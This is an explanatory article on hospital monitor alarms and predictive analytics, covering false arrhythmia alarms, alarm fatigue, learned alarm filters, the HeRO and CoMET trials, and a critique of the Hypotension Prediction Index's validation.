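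Some alarms were accurate but pointless because nobody had adjusted the settings. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, around the alarm's upper limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit or muted the atrial fibrillation alarm. The monitor generated an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

The six types of rhythm alarm that the nurses reviewed made up only about 3% of audible alarms. Breathing alarms were far more common, at 79 per bed per day, and the hospital's default settings made them audible, so they may have accounted for about two fifths of audible alarms. The monitors measured breathing through the ECG electrodes, and the reviewers often saw a flat breathing signal in patients who were breathing adequately, though they did not check these alarms systematically. Better rhythm software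 would therefore make the most urgent alarms more believable but would do little to make a unit quieter.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue occurs when staff become less responsive to alarms because they have heard too many false or unimportant ones. They may take longer to respond, silence an alarm without checking the patient, or switch it off permanently. In a case the press reported in 2010, a patient had a cardiac arrest after several low heart rate alarms that nobody on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

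The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. According to ECRI (2013), a patient safety organisation, 80 of them ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. These events are under-reported, and *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) cites a federal database with more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years. Both figures cover alarm-related deaths in general, not just deaths from alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* describes problems that include alarms that sound alike and default settings that nobody changed.

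More direct evidence comes from a children's hospital where researchers filmed 36 nurses at work. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* reports how long nurses took to reach or look in on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room. The researchers compared this with the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient had generated in the previous two hours:

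| Alarms needing no action in previous 2 hours | Intensive care response (minutes) | Ward response (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

These times come from a statistical model fitted to 647 alarms. The pattern is consistent with alarm fatigue, but the study was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. A nurse might respond slowly simply because they are busy with another patient. Nurses may also have judged correctly that a particular child's alarms were unimportant, since only 1% of the ward alarms for clinical conditions needed any action.

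A much larger study found a smaller effect. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm, and an extra 128 alarms an hour added one second. For low-severity alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and about five extra alarms an hour added one second. The two studies measured different things, however, because confirming an alarm is not the same as going to see the patient. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue (*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*), and the size of the effect is still uncertain.

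### The 2015 PhysioNet challenge

Drew and colleagues' reviewers could usually identify a false alarm from signals the monitor already had, so better software should be able to do the same. PhysioNet, an online archive of medical recordings, tested this with a contest in 2015, which Clifford, Silva and colleagues describe in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (2015). The organisers collected 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening rhythms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe. Each recording contained the five minutes before the alarm, with two ECG leads and at least one pulse or blood pressure signal. At least two experts had reviewed every alarm. Teams could study 750 recordings, and the organisers kept the other 500 hidden for testing.

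The score punished a silenced true alarm five times as heavily as a false alarm left on:

score = 100 × (TP + TN) ÷ (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

TP is the number of true alarms kept, TN the number of false alarms silenced, FP the number of false alarms kept, and FN the number of true alarms silenced. The hidden set had 157 true alarms and 343 false ones. A program that kept every alarm would score 31.4. A program that silenced every alarm would score 30.4, even though it would be right more than twice as often.

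The winning program scored 81.39. It silenced 88% of the false alarms (about 302) but also 8% of the true ones (about 13). According to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, the program's developers applied thresholds to features such as heart rate and blood pressure rather than using a neural network, and all the teams included some check of signal quality.

A second event let programs use another 30 seconds of data after the alarm. The winner kept 99% of true alarms and silenced 80% of false ones, for a score of 85.04. Without the extra data, the same team had kept 94% and silenced 77%. Waiting prevented most of the wrongly silenced alarms, but a 30-second delay is long when the heart has stopped. The standard for monitors required an alarm within 10 seconds of a cardiac event, and the organisers suggested reconsidering that requirement.

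The test set was also easier in some ways than a real unit. The organisers left out alarms on which the experts could not agree, and took no more than three alarms of each type from any patient (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015, *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*). So a patient like the one in San Francisco with 5,725 alarms would have had almost no influence on the scores.

### Learned filters in 2025 and 2026

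Ventricular tachycardia was the hardest rhythm for the best programs in the 2015 contest. In response, Lehman, Moody and colleagues (2023) published *VTaC*, a public collection of just over 5,000 ventricular tachycardia alarms, of which 29% are true. Several recent learned models use it, but their scores are not directly comparable with those from the contest, because the contest covered five rhythms.

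Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026), in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, used the fact that an electrical disturbance on the ECG does not change the flow of blood. They trained a neural network both to classify alarms and to estimate the settings that made a simple mathematical model of the arteries reproduce the patient's blood pressure. The second task was meant to discourage the network from relying on ECG patterns that did not match changes in the circulation. The finished filter uses only the classifier, without the artery model. With the 10 seconds of data before each alarm, it scored 85.08 on the contest's formula, against 80.08 for the best earlier method in their comparison. It kept 95.8% of true alarms, and 74.2% of the alarms it kept were true.

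Filters that use data from after the alarm can appear more accurate. Farayola, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings*, also trained deep learning models on this collection. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues list the AUROC of this earlier method as 0.973, against 0.961 for their own filter, but note that it used six minutes of signal, including some from after the alarm. A filter cannot use signal from after the alarm without delaying the warning.

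In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) describe a system that keeps an alarm, silences it or marks it for review. They chose the threshold for silencing so that, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of silenced alarms would be true. On the standard test set, the system silenced 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of true ones. In the worst of three runs, it silenced three of the 137 true alarms.

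The guarantee assumes that alarms are independent, although several can come from the same recording. It also limits the share of silenced alarms that are true, but a clinician would want to know what share of true alarms the system silences. When Syed and Yasaei relaxed the limit to 10% in a larger internal test, the system silenced 16% of all true alarms. The limit also does not hold for every group of patients. At the 5% setting, 7.5% of silenced alarms were true in recordings without a usable pulse or arterial pressure signal, compared with 2.9% in those with all signals.

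All of these filters ran on stored recordings from intensive care. None of the studies tested them on wards or let them silence alarms for patients under treatment, and Syed and Yasaei state that their system is not validated for bedside use. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a 2026 review, describes neural networks for newborns that cut false slow-heart-rate alarms by about 36% while still detecting 99.2% of true events, but it found no prospective evidence that silencing alarms this way improves babies' health.

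### Silencing alarms and adding new ones

A filter checks whether an alarm about the patient's present condition is true. It can only reduce the number of alarms, and its main danger is silencing the alarm for a real emergency. A forecasting model warns of future events. Unless the hospital switches off other alarms, every forecast alert adds to the existing ones, so a model can predict well and still make alarm fatigue worse.

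*Machine learning-based early detection of abnormal heart rate in critically ill patients* (2026) describes a model that warns 75 minutes before a patient's heart rate leaves the normal range. The monitor would still sound when the heart rate crossed its alarm limit. Staff could therefore get two alarms for each event the model predicted correctly, plus alarms from wrong forecasts. The developers have demonstrated their alert system on only one simulated patient.

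False forecasts are also harder to dismiss than false monitor alarms. A nurse can often rule out asystole by looking at the patient, but a patient who looks well now may still deteriorate in six hours. The nurse may have to keep checking, and most of those checks will find nothing if serious events are rare. The number of alerts therefore matters as much as the AUROC for systems such as circEWS, which forecasts circulatory failure, and Epic's sepsis model.

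A better forecast can reduce the number of alarms if it replaces one that gives more false alarms. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) compares the machine learning model DeepiCARS with NEWS2 in intensive care patients. With sensitivity at least as high as that of NEWS2 at a threshold of 7, DeepiCARS generated about one-seventeenth as many alarms per bed per day. A unit that already uses NEWS2 alerts at that threshold could have far fewer of these alerts after switching to DeepiCARS, but a unit without them would be adding new alarms.

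## Heart-rhythm risk displays: the HeRO and CoMET trials

Researchers at the University of Virginia have developed two systems that show each patient's changing risk on a screen and leave staff to decide what to do. HeRO (heart rate observation) estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. CoMET (Continuous Monitoring of Event Trajectories) applies the same approach to several kinds of deterioration in older children and adults. Because these displays don't sound alarms, they add no noise to a ward, but they can help only if someone looks at them and acts.

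The group tested both displays in large randomized trials. Fewer babies died when staff could see the HeRO score, but the CoMET display did not improve patients' outcomes.

### How infection changes a premature baby's heartbeat

A healthy baby's heart rate constantly rises and falls slightly, as one set of nerves speeds up the heart's natural pacemaker and another slows it down. In a premature baby with sepsis, these variations shrink and the heart repeatedly slows for a short time. Hicks and Fairchild (2013), in *HeRO monitoring in the NICU*, compare this to the heartbeat of a fetus that is short of oxygen. The changes often begin before the baby looks ill, but staff cannot pick them out as the signal scrolls past on an ordinary monitor. The average heart rate is little help, as it rose only from 159 to 160 beats a minute near the time of diagnosis in the HeRO trial (Sullivan and Fairchild,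 2024, *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis*).

One explanation for the brief slowings involves the vagus nerve, which slows the heart and also helps restrain inflammation. When bacteria invade, the nerve releases a chemical that makes immune cells produce fewer inflammatory proteins, and the same nerve activity may slow the heart. Sullivan and Fairchild describe an experiment in which mice injected with bacteria or yeast developed repeated slowings, along with activity in the parts of the brainstem that control the vagus nerve. Atropine, a drug that blocks the nerve's effect on the heart, stopped the slowings.

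HeRO's developers had earlier doubted this explanation. In *Real-time monitoring of sinus node modulation in human infants*, Moorman, Griffin and Lake (2007) found that when the babies' heart rates slowed, the electrical signal took less time to pass from the upper to the lower chambers of the heart, although vagal activity normally lengthens that delay. They suggested that inflammatory proteins in the blood might be disturbing the pacemaker cells directly.

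The cause of the loss of variability is also uncertain. Sullivan and Fairchild discuss a study of newborn piglets given a bacterial toxin, in which a faster heart rate accounted for all of the fall in variability. This explanation may not apply to premature babies, because the piglets were born at term and the premature babies in the HeRO trial had almost no rise in average heart rate. If it did apply, a monitor could simply track heart rate. A score can be predictive before its mechanism is settled, but knowing the mechanism would help staff recognise when a high score has another cause.

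### Three measures and one equation

HeRO begins with the intervals between heartbeats, known as RR intervals, over the previous 12 hours. It calculates three quantities from them.

The first is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the intervals are spread. It is expected to be low in sepsis, when the intervals vary little. But the brief slowings increase the spread, so a sick baby can have a normal standard deviation. For example, intervals of 390, 395, 400, 405 and 410 milliseconds have a standard deviation of 7.9. If a slowing lengthens the last interval to 430, the standard deviation rises to 15.6, which makes the baby seem healthier.

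Kovatchev, Farhy and colleagues (2003), in *Sample asymmetry analysis of heart rate characteristics with application to Neonatal sepsis*, introduced the second measure to describe the shape of the spread. Sample asymmetry compares the long intervals with the short ones:

sample asymmetry = (sum of squared distances from the median, for intervals above it) ÷ (the same sum for intervals below it)

In the first set of five intervals, both sums are 125 and the ratio is 1. After the slowing, the upper sum is 925 and the ratio is 7.4. The measure therefore rises when the heart's slowing outweighs its speeding up. Real recordings contain thousands of beats, so one long interval has far less influence than in this example.

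The third measure, sample entropy, describes how irregular the sequence is. The program takes a short run of intervals and looks for other runs that match it within a set tolerance. It then checks how many of those pairs still match when each run is extended by one beat:

sample entropy = −ln(pairs that still match ÷ pairs that matched before)

If 30 of 100 matching pairs still match when the next beat is included, the entropy is 1.20. If 80 still match, it is 0.22, because the next beat is easier to predict. Healthy heartbeats are fairly irregular, so low entropy is a warning sign. A few deep slowings of the heart rate can also lower the entropy. Programs often set the tolerance for a match as a fraction of the standard deviation. The slowings increase the standard deviation, which widens the tolerance, so more of the ordinary beats count as matches.

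A logistic regression combines the three measures:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + b₁ × standard deviation + b₂ × sample asymmetry + b₃ × sample entropy

Here p is the chance of sepsis in the next 24 hours, and the developers estimated a and the three weights from patient records. Low variability, high asymmetry and low entropy all raise p. The HeRO score is p divided by the average risk, so a baby with a score of 3 has three times the average risk. This learned model is very simple compared with later systems, and most of the ingenuity went into choosing its inputs.

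The developers fitted the equation to records from more than 300 very small babies at the University of Virginia, who together had over 100 episodes of sepsis. They then tested it at Wake Forest University, as reported in *Abnormal heart rate characteristics preceding neonatal sepsis and sepsis-like illness* (2003).

Even a baby with a high score is unlikely to develop sepsis on any given day. The average risk of proven sepsis in the next 24 hours was 0.62% in the HeRO trial data, so a score of 4 corresponds to a risk of about 2.5%. The developers later reported an AUROC of 0.744 for the score, almost the same as the 0.745 they obtained from birth weight, age, prematurity and whether the baby had a breathing tube. Combining the score with these factors raised the AUROC to 0.775. The score's advantage is that it changes from hour to hour, while birth weight cannot be used to predict which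 day an infection will start.

Hicks and Fairchild list many other things that raise the score, including breathing problems, surgery, bleeding in the brain, abnormal heart rhythms, and drugs such as atropine. Necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of premature babies, also raises it. In cases of the disease that needed surgery, the score rose significantly 16 hours before diagnosis. Hicks and Fairchild set no score at which every baby should get antibiotics. They advise staff to examine the baby, ask the nurse or mother about any change, and look at the trend over the past week before deciding whether to wait, run tests or start treatment.

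### The HeRO trial

*Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring in very low birth weight* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomized trial of 3,003 babies who weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth, run in nine American neonatal intensive care units from April 2004 to May 2010. HeRO monitored every baby, but staff could see the score for only half. The screen showed the current score, updated hourly, and its course over the past five days. The researchers taught staff to check the baby and consider blood tests when the score rose, but did not require any response.

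| Outcome | Score displayed (1,500 babies) | Score hidden (1,489 babies) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off a ventilator, out of 120 (primary outcome) | 95.9 | 93.6 | 0.08 |
| Deaths | 122 (8.1%) | 152 (10.2%) | 0.04 |
| Days on a ventilator | 12.9 | 13.0 | 0.91 |
| Days in intensive care | 59.6 | 58.7 | 0.47 |
| Days on antibiotics | 15.7 | 15.0 | 0.31 |
| Blood cultures per month | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
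| Deaths within 30 days of first proven sepsis | 36 of 358 (10.0%) | 61 of 379 (16.1%) | 0.01 |

The hazard ratio for death was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.99). Babies whose scores were visible died at a rate about 22% lower than those whose scores were hidden, but the data were also compatible with almost no benefit. If the effect is real, displaying the score saves one life for every 48 babies, which would be a large benefit from a display that uses signals the monitor already collects.

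However, mortality was a secondary outcome. The primary outcome was days alive and off a ventilator, and its 2.3-day improvement was not statistically significant. The two outcomes overlap heavily, because a baby who dies loses all the remaining days. Time on a ventilator was almost identical in the two groups, so nearly all of the improvement came from the difference in deaths.

The mortality result is also fragile. It was one of four secondary outcomes, and if a treatment affects none of four independent outcomes, there is a 19% chance that at least one will have a P value below 0.05. A simple comparison of the two death rates gives a P value of about 0.049, and one more death in the display group would have raised it to about 0.057.

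The pattern of deaths fits the intended mechanism. The display group had 30 fewer deaths in total, and 25 fewer in the 30 days after a first proven sepsis. Extra testing could have produced the second difference by finding milder infections, which would make sepsis look less deadly. But the display group had slightly fewer babies with proven sepsis, so extra testing is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

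In *Septicemia mortality reduction in neonates in a heart rate characteristics monitoring trial*, Fairchild, Schelonka and colleagues (2013) later examined the infections in more detail. They counted 700 babies with bloodstream infections, slightly fewer than in the original report, and found 30-day mortality of 11.8% with the display and 19.6% without it. Among babies who never had such an infection, mortality did not differ significantly between the two groups. Babies in the display group also had fewer large, sudden rises in the score in the days before diagnosis, possibly because staff were catching infections sooner. Nobody could test this directly because the moment an infection begins is unknown.

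The main drawback was extra testing. Babies in the display group had about 10% more blood cultures, and a blood draw is not trivial for a baby weighing under a kilogram. Antibiotic use rose by 5% overall, which was not statistically significant. Hicks and Fairchild report that it rose from 29 days to 32 among babies who had bloodstream infections but did not rise among uninfected babies.

The benefit appeared to be mainly in the smallest babies. Among those under 1,000 grams, 13.2% died with the display and 17.6% without it. Heavier babies showed no sign of a benefit, but they accounted for only 15% of deaths, and the difference in the display's effect between the two weight groups was not statistically significant.

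Medical Predictive Science Corporation, which makes HeRO, supplied the monitors and the software for collecting and managing the trial's data. Its staff also corrected some older database entries at the written request of the hospitals or the university's trials office. Moorman and Lake, two of the system's developers, held shares in the company and consulted for it. As safeguards, the trials office checked every death against medical records, and an independent statistician analysed the data. Moorman and colleagues state that neither the company nor the National Institutes of Health, which also funded the trial, had any role in the design or analysis. Although staff knew which babies had a visible score, death is a hard outcome to misjudge.

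*The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, a later account by the developers, credits the display with saving lives, shortening hospital stays and reducing neurodevelopmental problems. The original report found no difference in time spent in intensive care. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* describes the neurodevelopmental benefit more narrowly, as better survival without impairment among babies who had bacterial infections. These are further analyses of the same trial, so they do not independently confirm its findings.

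### HeRO outside the original trial

*Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined with biomarker screening* (Kurul, van Ackeren and colleagues, 2022) describes how doctors in Rotterdam paired HeRO with blood tests for inflammation. Doctors could order the tests when a baby's score rose by more than 2 points, and they started antibiotics if the results were high. They immediately treated any baby who already looked septic.

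The researchers compared 515 very premature babies admitted before the change with 620 admitted afterwards. Death within ten days of a blood culture for suspected sepsis fell from 10.3% of episodes to 7.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.13). Overall mortality was 12.0% before the change and 11.3% after. Babies with sepsis had less organ failure after the change, and the use of blood cultures and antibiotics did not increase. The typical number of blood draws per baby for the inflammation tests rose from one to three.

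These results are compatible with a benefit, but the study compared two periods and tested HeRO together with the blood tests. The hospital also introduced a new anti-inflammatory treatment in the last six months. Leaving those months out made little difference, though adjusting for trends in treatment slightly weakened the estimated effect. Kurul and colleagues had added the blood tests partly because more than 90% of raised scores in an earlier study of 2,384 patients were unrelated to sepsis.

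A Swiss study measured the score's accuracy. Rio, Ramelet and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring of heart rate characteristics to detect neonatal sepsis*, compared 59 babies who had proven sepsis with 123 similar babies who did not. In the two days before the blood culture, a score above 2 had a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 79%. Accuracy depended strongly on how premature the baby was:

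| Time of birth | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Before 28 weeks | 76% | 63% |
| After 32 weeks | 25% | 97% |

The most premature babies often have unstable heart rates even without an infection, so a score of 2 is weaker evidence of sepsis in them than in more mature babies. That is a reason to compare each baby's score with the baby's earlier scores, as Hicks and Fairchild recommend.

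### CoMET on a cardiology ward

CoMET uses more inputs than HeRO. In the version for adult heart patients that Keim-Malpass and colleagues describe in their trial protocol, the software samples the ECG 200 times a second to measure the intervals between beats and estimate breathing rate. It also uses other monitor readings taken every two seconds, laboratory results, and the vital signs that nurses enter in the chart. It computes measures such as heart rate variability and entropy from these data, and statistical models convert them into a fold-increase in the risk of deterioration. The display updates every 15 minutes.

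Each patient appears on the screen as a comet. Its head marks the current risk on two axes, one for cardiovascular and one for respiratory instability, and its tail traces the previous three hours. Staff can therefore tell a patient whose risk has been high for hours from one whose risk has just risen. A single National Early Warning Score total does not show this difference.

As with HeRO, the score is relative, so a patient with three times the average risk on a ward where few patients deteriorate can have a lower absolute risk than a patient with an average score in intensive care.

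The CoMET trial began in January 2021 on an 85-bed floor for cardiology and heart surgery patients at the University of Virginia's hospital. The researchers divided the floor's 56 rooms into 14 clusters and, every two months, randomly assigned each cluster to show or hide the scores. Patients were given rooms as usual. For those in display rooms, nurses checked the scores along with the vital signs, and research coordinators brought up the display on ward rounds.

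If a score rose by 2 or more within three hours, the guidelines suggested that a nurse assess the patient and consider telling a doctor or nurse practitioner. Both steps were optional, whereas some hospital programmes require a response. The researchers had chosen the threshold with alarm fatigue in mind. In older records, such a rise occurred two or three times per ward per day, or about once every three shifts for an individual nurse.

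The primary outcome was the number of hours free from deterioration in the first 21 days. A patient who went home without an event counted as having the full 504 hours, and a patient who died counted as having none. A patient who had an emergency transfer to intensive care in the 26th hour counted as having 25 hours. When a patient moved to another bed, the researchers stopped counting, because the new room might be in the other group.

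*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) found that displaying the scores did not improve outcomes. The trial covered 10,422 hospital visits, almost exactly the planned number. Clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of display beds.

The developers were closely involved in this trial too. The team included J. Randall Moorman, who led the HeRO trial, and staff from AMP3D, the company behind CoMET. The project also had a $1.2 million federal research grant, according to UVA School of Nursing's *$1.2M AHRQ Grant to Study the Power of Prediction*. The developers had an interest in the trial succeeding, which if anything makes its disappointing result more believable.

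### CoMET in children's intensive care

The same university introduced CoMET in its 24-bed children's intensive care unit. *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display* (Spaeder, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared cardiac arrests in the 18 months before the display with the 18 months after, excluding a three-month changeover.

The children's version uses random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. One model estimates the risk of sepsis within 12 hours and supplies the cardiovascular score. The other estimates the risk of an emergency intubation and supplies the respiratory score. The display also ranks the children by a combined score:

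combined score = √(cardiovascular score² + respiratory score²)

A child with scores of 3 and 4, for example, has a combined score of 5. The developers did not train either model to predict cardiac arrest, because arrests were too rare. They expected the early signs of sepsis and respiratory failure to overlap with those of an approaching arrest.

The unit had 26 arrests before the change and 25 afterwards, when it was busier. The rate fell from 3.0 to 2.4 per 1,000 patient days, but the difference was not statistically significant. Arrests in which staff could not restart the child's circulation fell more sharply, from 1.4 to 0.4 per 1,000 patient days (P = 0.01), or from about 12 arrests to about 4.

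Spaeder and colleagues suggest that the display may have helped staff prepare for risky procedures such as intubation, but better resuscitation alone could produce the same pattern. The share of children who died after an arrest did not differ between the periods, and the researchers did not adjust for changes in the children's ages or illnesses.

The unit's protocol also required staff to respond to the display by calling a doctor or advanced practitioner to evaluate any child whose score had risen by 2 in three hours or gone above 4. The second trigger alone occurred about 21 times a day. The researchers did not measure how often staff followed the protocol or how much work it created, so the study cannot show whether the required response made a difference.

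### Why the two trials may have differed

HeRO had a narrower task than CoMET. Its patients were all very small premature babies, and about a quarter of them developed proven sepsis during the trial. Adults on a cardiology ward can deteriorate from heart failure, bleeding, infection or lung problems, each with its own early signs. Their heartbeats may also be harder to interpret. Hicks and Fairchild warn that abnormal rhythms, which are common among heart patients, can raise the HeRO score without any infection. Still, many of HeRO's raised scores had causes other than sepsis, so its narrower task is at best part of the explanation.

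How staff could respond to a warning may matter more. A doctor worried by a HeRO score can take a blood culture and start antibiotics within the hour, and early treatment works better. The right response to a rising CoMET score is less clear. Keim-Malpass and colleagues list a blood culture, oxygen, a call to the rapid response team or another look in an hour as reasonable responses. An accurate warning may make no difference if the nurse cannot find the cause. HeRO's benefit was concentrated among babies with sepsis, which supports this explanation, although neither trial tested it directly.

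Like the MERIT trial of medical emergency teams, the CoMET trial counted even a well-timed emergency transfer to intensive care as a failure, which could have hidden a benefit. The HeRO trial did not count an earlier blood test or course of antibiotics as a failure.

Patient movement is a weaker explanation. The researchers had expected changes of room or group to remove 11% of patients from the main analysis, and they made the trial larger to allow for it. If the display cut deterioration by 20% and 11% of patients got no benefit because they had moved, the measured reduction would still be about 18%. Movement could have a larger effect if staff tended to move patients they were worried about. The analysis would then stop following those patients just before many of them deteriorated, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

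Staff who learned to watch for subtle changes in one room may have become more alert in the next, which would shrink the difference between the groups. But the HeRO trial had the same weakness, since babies with visible scores and babies with hidden scores shared the same units and nurses.

Chance could account for much of the contrast. If 5% of the cardiology patients would normally deteriorate and the display prevented a fifth of those events, a trial with 10,422 visits would have about a 70% chance of detecting the effect, and less after accounting for clustering by room, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

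The HeRO result could equally have been lucky. Even if the display does lower mortality from 10.2% to 8.1%, an identical second trial would have only about a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Results that only just reach significance also tend to overestimate the true effect. Neither trial showed a significant benefit on its primary outcome, so their results differ less than the headline findings suggest. Sullivan and Fairchild call for randomized trials of new warning systems for newborns. A second trial of HeRO would also be useful, because the evidence that it saves lives still comes mainly from the first.

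## The Hypotension Prediction Index

The Hypotension Prediction Index warns an anaesthetist or intensive care doctor that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall, a narrower task than that of HeRO or CoMET. Edwards Lifesciences, an American medical device company, developed it as software for its bedside monitors. BD bought that part of the business in September 2024 and now sells the index. The index uses a single signal, the arterial pressure wave, which the monitor picks up through a catheter in an artery or a cuff around a finger, whereas circEWS forecasts circulatory failure from many kinds of patient data. The monitor displays the index as a number from 0 to 100 and sounds an alarm at 85.

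The index forecasts episodes in which mean arterial pressure stays below 65 mm Hg for at least a minute. Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, analysed records from 2,022 patients, 83% of them in surgery and the rest in intensive care. Most had at least one such episode, and a typical episode lasted two minutes. Patients whose blood pressure stays low for longer during surgery are more likely to have kidney injury afterwards, so doctors hoped a few minutes' notice would let them protect the kidneys.

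Critics have asked whether the index predicts low pressure any better than the current pressure reading, which every such monitor already displays.

### From pressure wave to index

Each heartbeat sends a wave of pressure through the arteries. The wave's shape depends on how hard the heart contracts, how much blood it ejects and how constricted the vessels are. When a patient loses blood, the body can compensate at first, so the mean pressure may hold steady while the shape of the wave changes. Feras Hatib and colleagues introduced the index in 2018 to detect those early changes.

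They trained it on about 9,100 hours of pressure-wave recordings from 1,334 patients, which included 25,461 episodes of low pressure. Their program calculated 3,022 features of each heartbeat. It also tried 2,603,125 combinations of features, and the final model kept 23, according to *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022). A computer did most of the searching for useful features, whereas HeRO's developers had chosen three measures to match known effects of infection on the heartbeat.

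The model is a logistic regression, like HeRO's, but with 23 inputs instead of three. The monitor displays the probability that the model calculates. The features and their weights are trade secrets.

Hatib and colleagues reported these results:

| Time before low pressure | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | 92% | 0.97 |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 90% | 0.95 |
| 15 minutes | 88% | 87% | 0.95 |

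They also tested the index on 204 patients whose data they had not used in training. Enevoldsen and Vistisen report an AUROC of 0.95 at five minutes for that group.

### The missing readings

Enevoldsen and Vistisen became suspicious because the index seemed too accurate at one threshold, where it caught more than 60% of episodes with a specificity of about 100%, so its alerts were practically never wrong. *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, an editorial accompanying their article, calls such accuracy possible but unlikely, since bleeding, the surgeon's handling of organs and anaesthetic drugs can lower blood pressure during surgery.

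They traced the problem to how Hatib and colleagues chose their readings. For patients about to have low pressure, Hatib's team took the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before the episode, whatever the pressure was at that moment. For comparison, the team took readings from the middle of 30-minute stretches in which the pressure stayed above 75 mm Hg, at least 20 minutes away from any episode.

Every comparison reading was therefore above 75, which excluded readings from a patient who spent an hour at 70 without dropping below 65. Any reading below 75 in the data had to come from someone whose pressure was about to fall.

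Ten invented readings illustrate the effect. Suppose the patients with readings of 78, 85 and 92 stayed above 75 for the whole half hour around those readings.

| Current mean pressure (mm Hg) | What happened next | Included under the 2018 rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | Fell below 65 | Yes |
| 69 | Stayed above 65 | No |
| 70 | Fell below 65 | Yes |
| 72 | Stayed above 65 | No |
| 73 | Fell below 65 | Yes |
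| 74 | Stayed above 65 | No |
| 78 | Stayed above 65 | Yes |
| 80 | Fell below 65 | Yes |
| 85 | Stayed above 65 | Yes |
| 92 | Stayed above 65 | Yes |

A very simple predictor is an alarm that sounds whenever the current pressure is below 75. With all ten readings, it catches three of the four falls but also sounds for three of the six patients who stay stable, so half its alerts are wrong. The 2018 rule excludes those three stable patients. The alarm still catches three of the four falls, but it has no false alerts and its specificity is 100%. The exclusion alone raises the AUROC of current pressure from 0.71 to 0.92.

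Enevoldsen and Vistisen found the same pattern in a larger simulation. When they deleted stable patients' readings below 75, the AUROC rose markedly and the ROC curve had the odd shape they had noticed in the original study.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen argue that the selection may have made the index itself worse, as well as inflating its measured performance. In the training data, a pressure below 75 was always followed by a fall, so using any other feature could only make predictions worse in that range. A model trained on such data would learn to rely mostly on current pressure and would overestimate the risk for patients whose pressure is between 65 and 75. The two researchers present this as speculation because they could not inspect the model.

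The original study also used a weak baseline. It compared the index with the change in blood pressure over a few minutes and did not report how well the current pressure would have predicted hypotension.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen found eight later studies. Three selected readings in the same biased way, and another three appear to have done so, since their curves had similar shapes, but they did not fully explain their selection. One study avoided the bias by taking readings a few minutes before both the episodes and the stable periods. Its AUROC was 0.768, though it had only 77 episodes.

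Even that study started from known outcomes and worked backwards, so the researchers' choices determined how common low pressure was in the data, and so the positive predictive value. An anaesthetist therefore cannot use the published figures to judge how often an alarm will be right. The 2018 study reported 93.2% for index values above 39, and the study with 77 episodes reported 12.6% for values above 85.

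### The developers' reply

In response, Davies and colleagues started with every usable reading outside an episode of low pressure, including those between 65 and 75, and checked whether an episode followed within 5, 10 or 15 minutes. The table gives the AUROCs they reported. Five of the 14 authors, including Hatib, were Edwards employees, and most of the others had received money from the company.

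| Minutes ahead | Index, original method | Index, forward method | Current pressure, forward method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

The index lost little accuracy, and Davies and colleagues conclude that it predicts low pressure well whichever method is used. But on the critics' main question, the last column shows that current pressure did at least as well as the index at all three intervals. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found a large advantage for the index (0.926 against 0.807), which did not appear in this larger data set.

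One of Davies and colleagues' arguments for the index is that the band from 65 to 75 is a grey zone, because studies disagree about the pressure at which organs start to suffer harm. This disagreement justifies leaving out patients whose pressure ends up in the band, since it is unclear whether they count as cases, but it doesn't justify leaving out stable patients whose pressure starts there. The bias came from selecting patients by their starting pressure.

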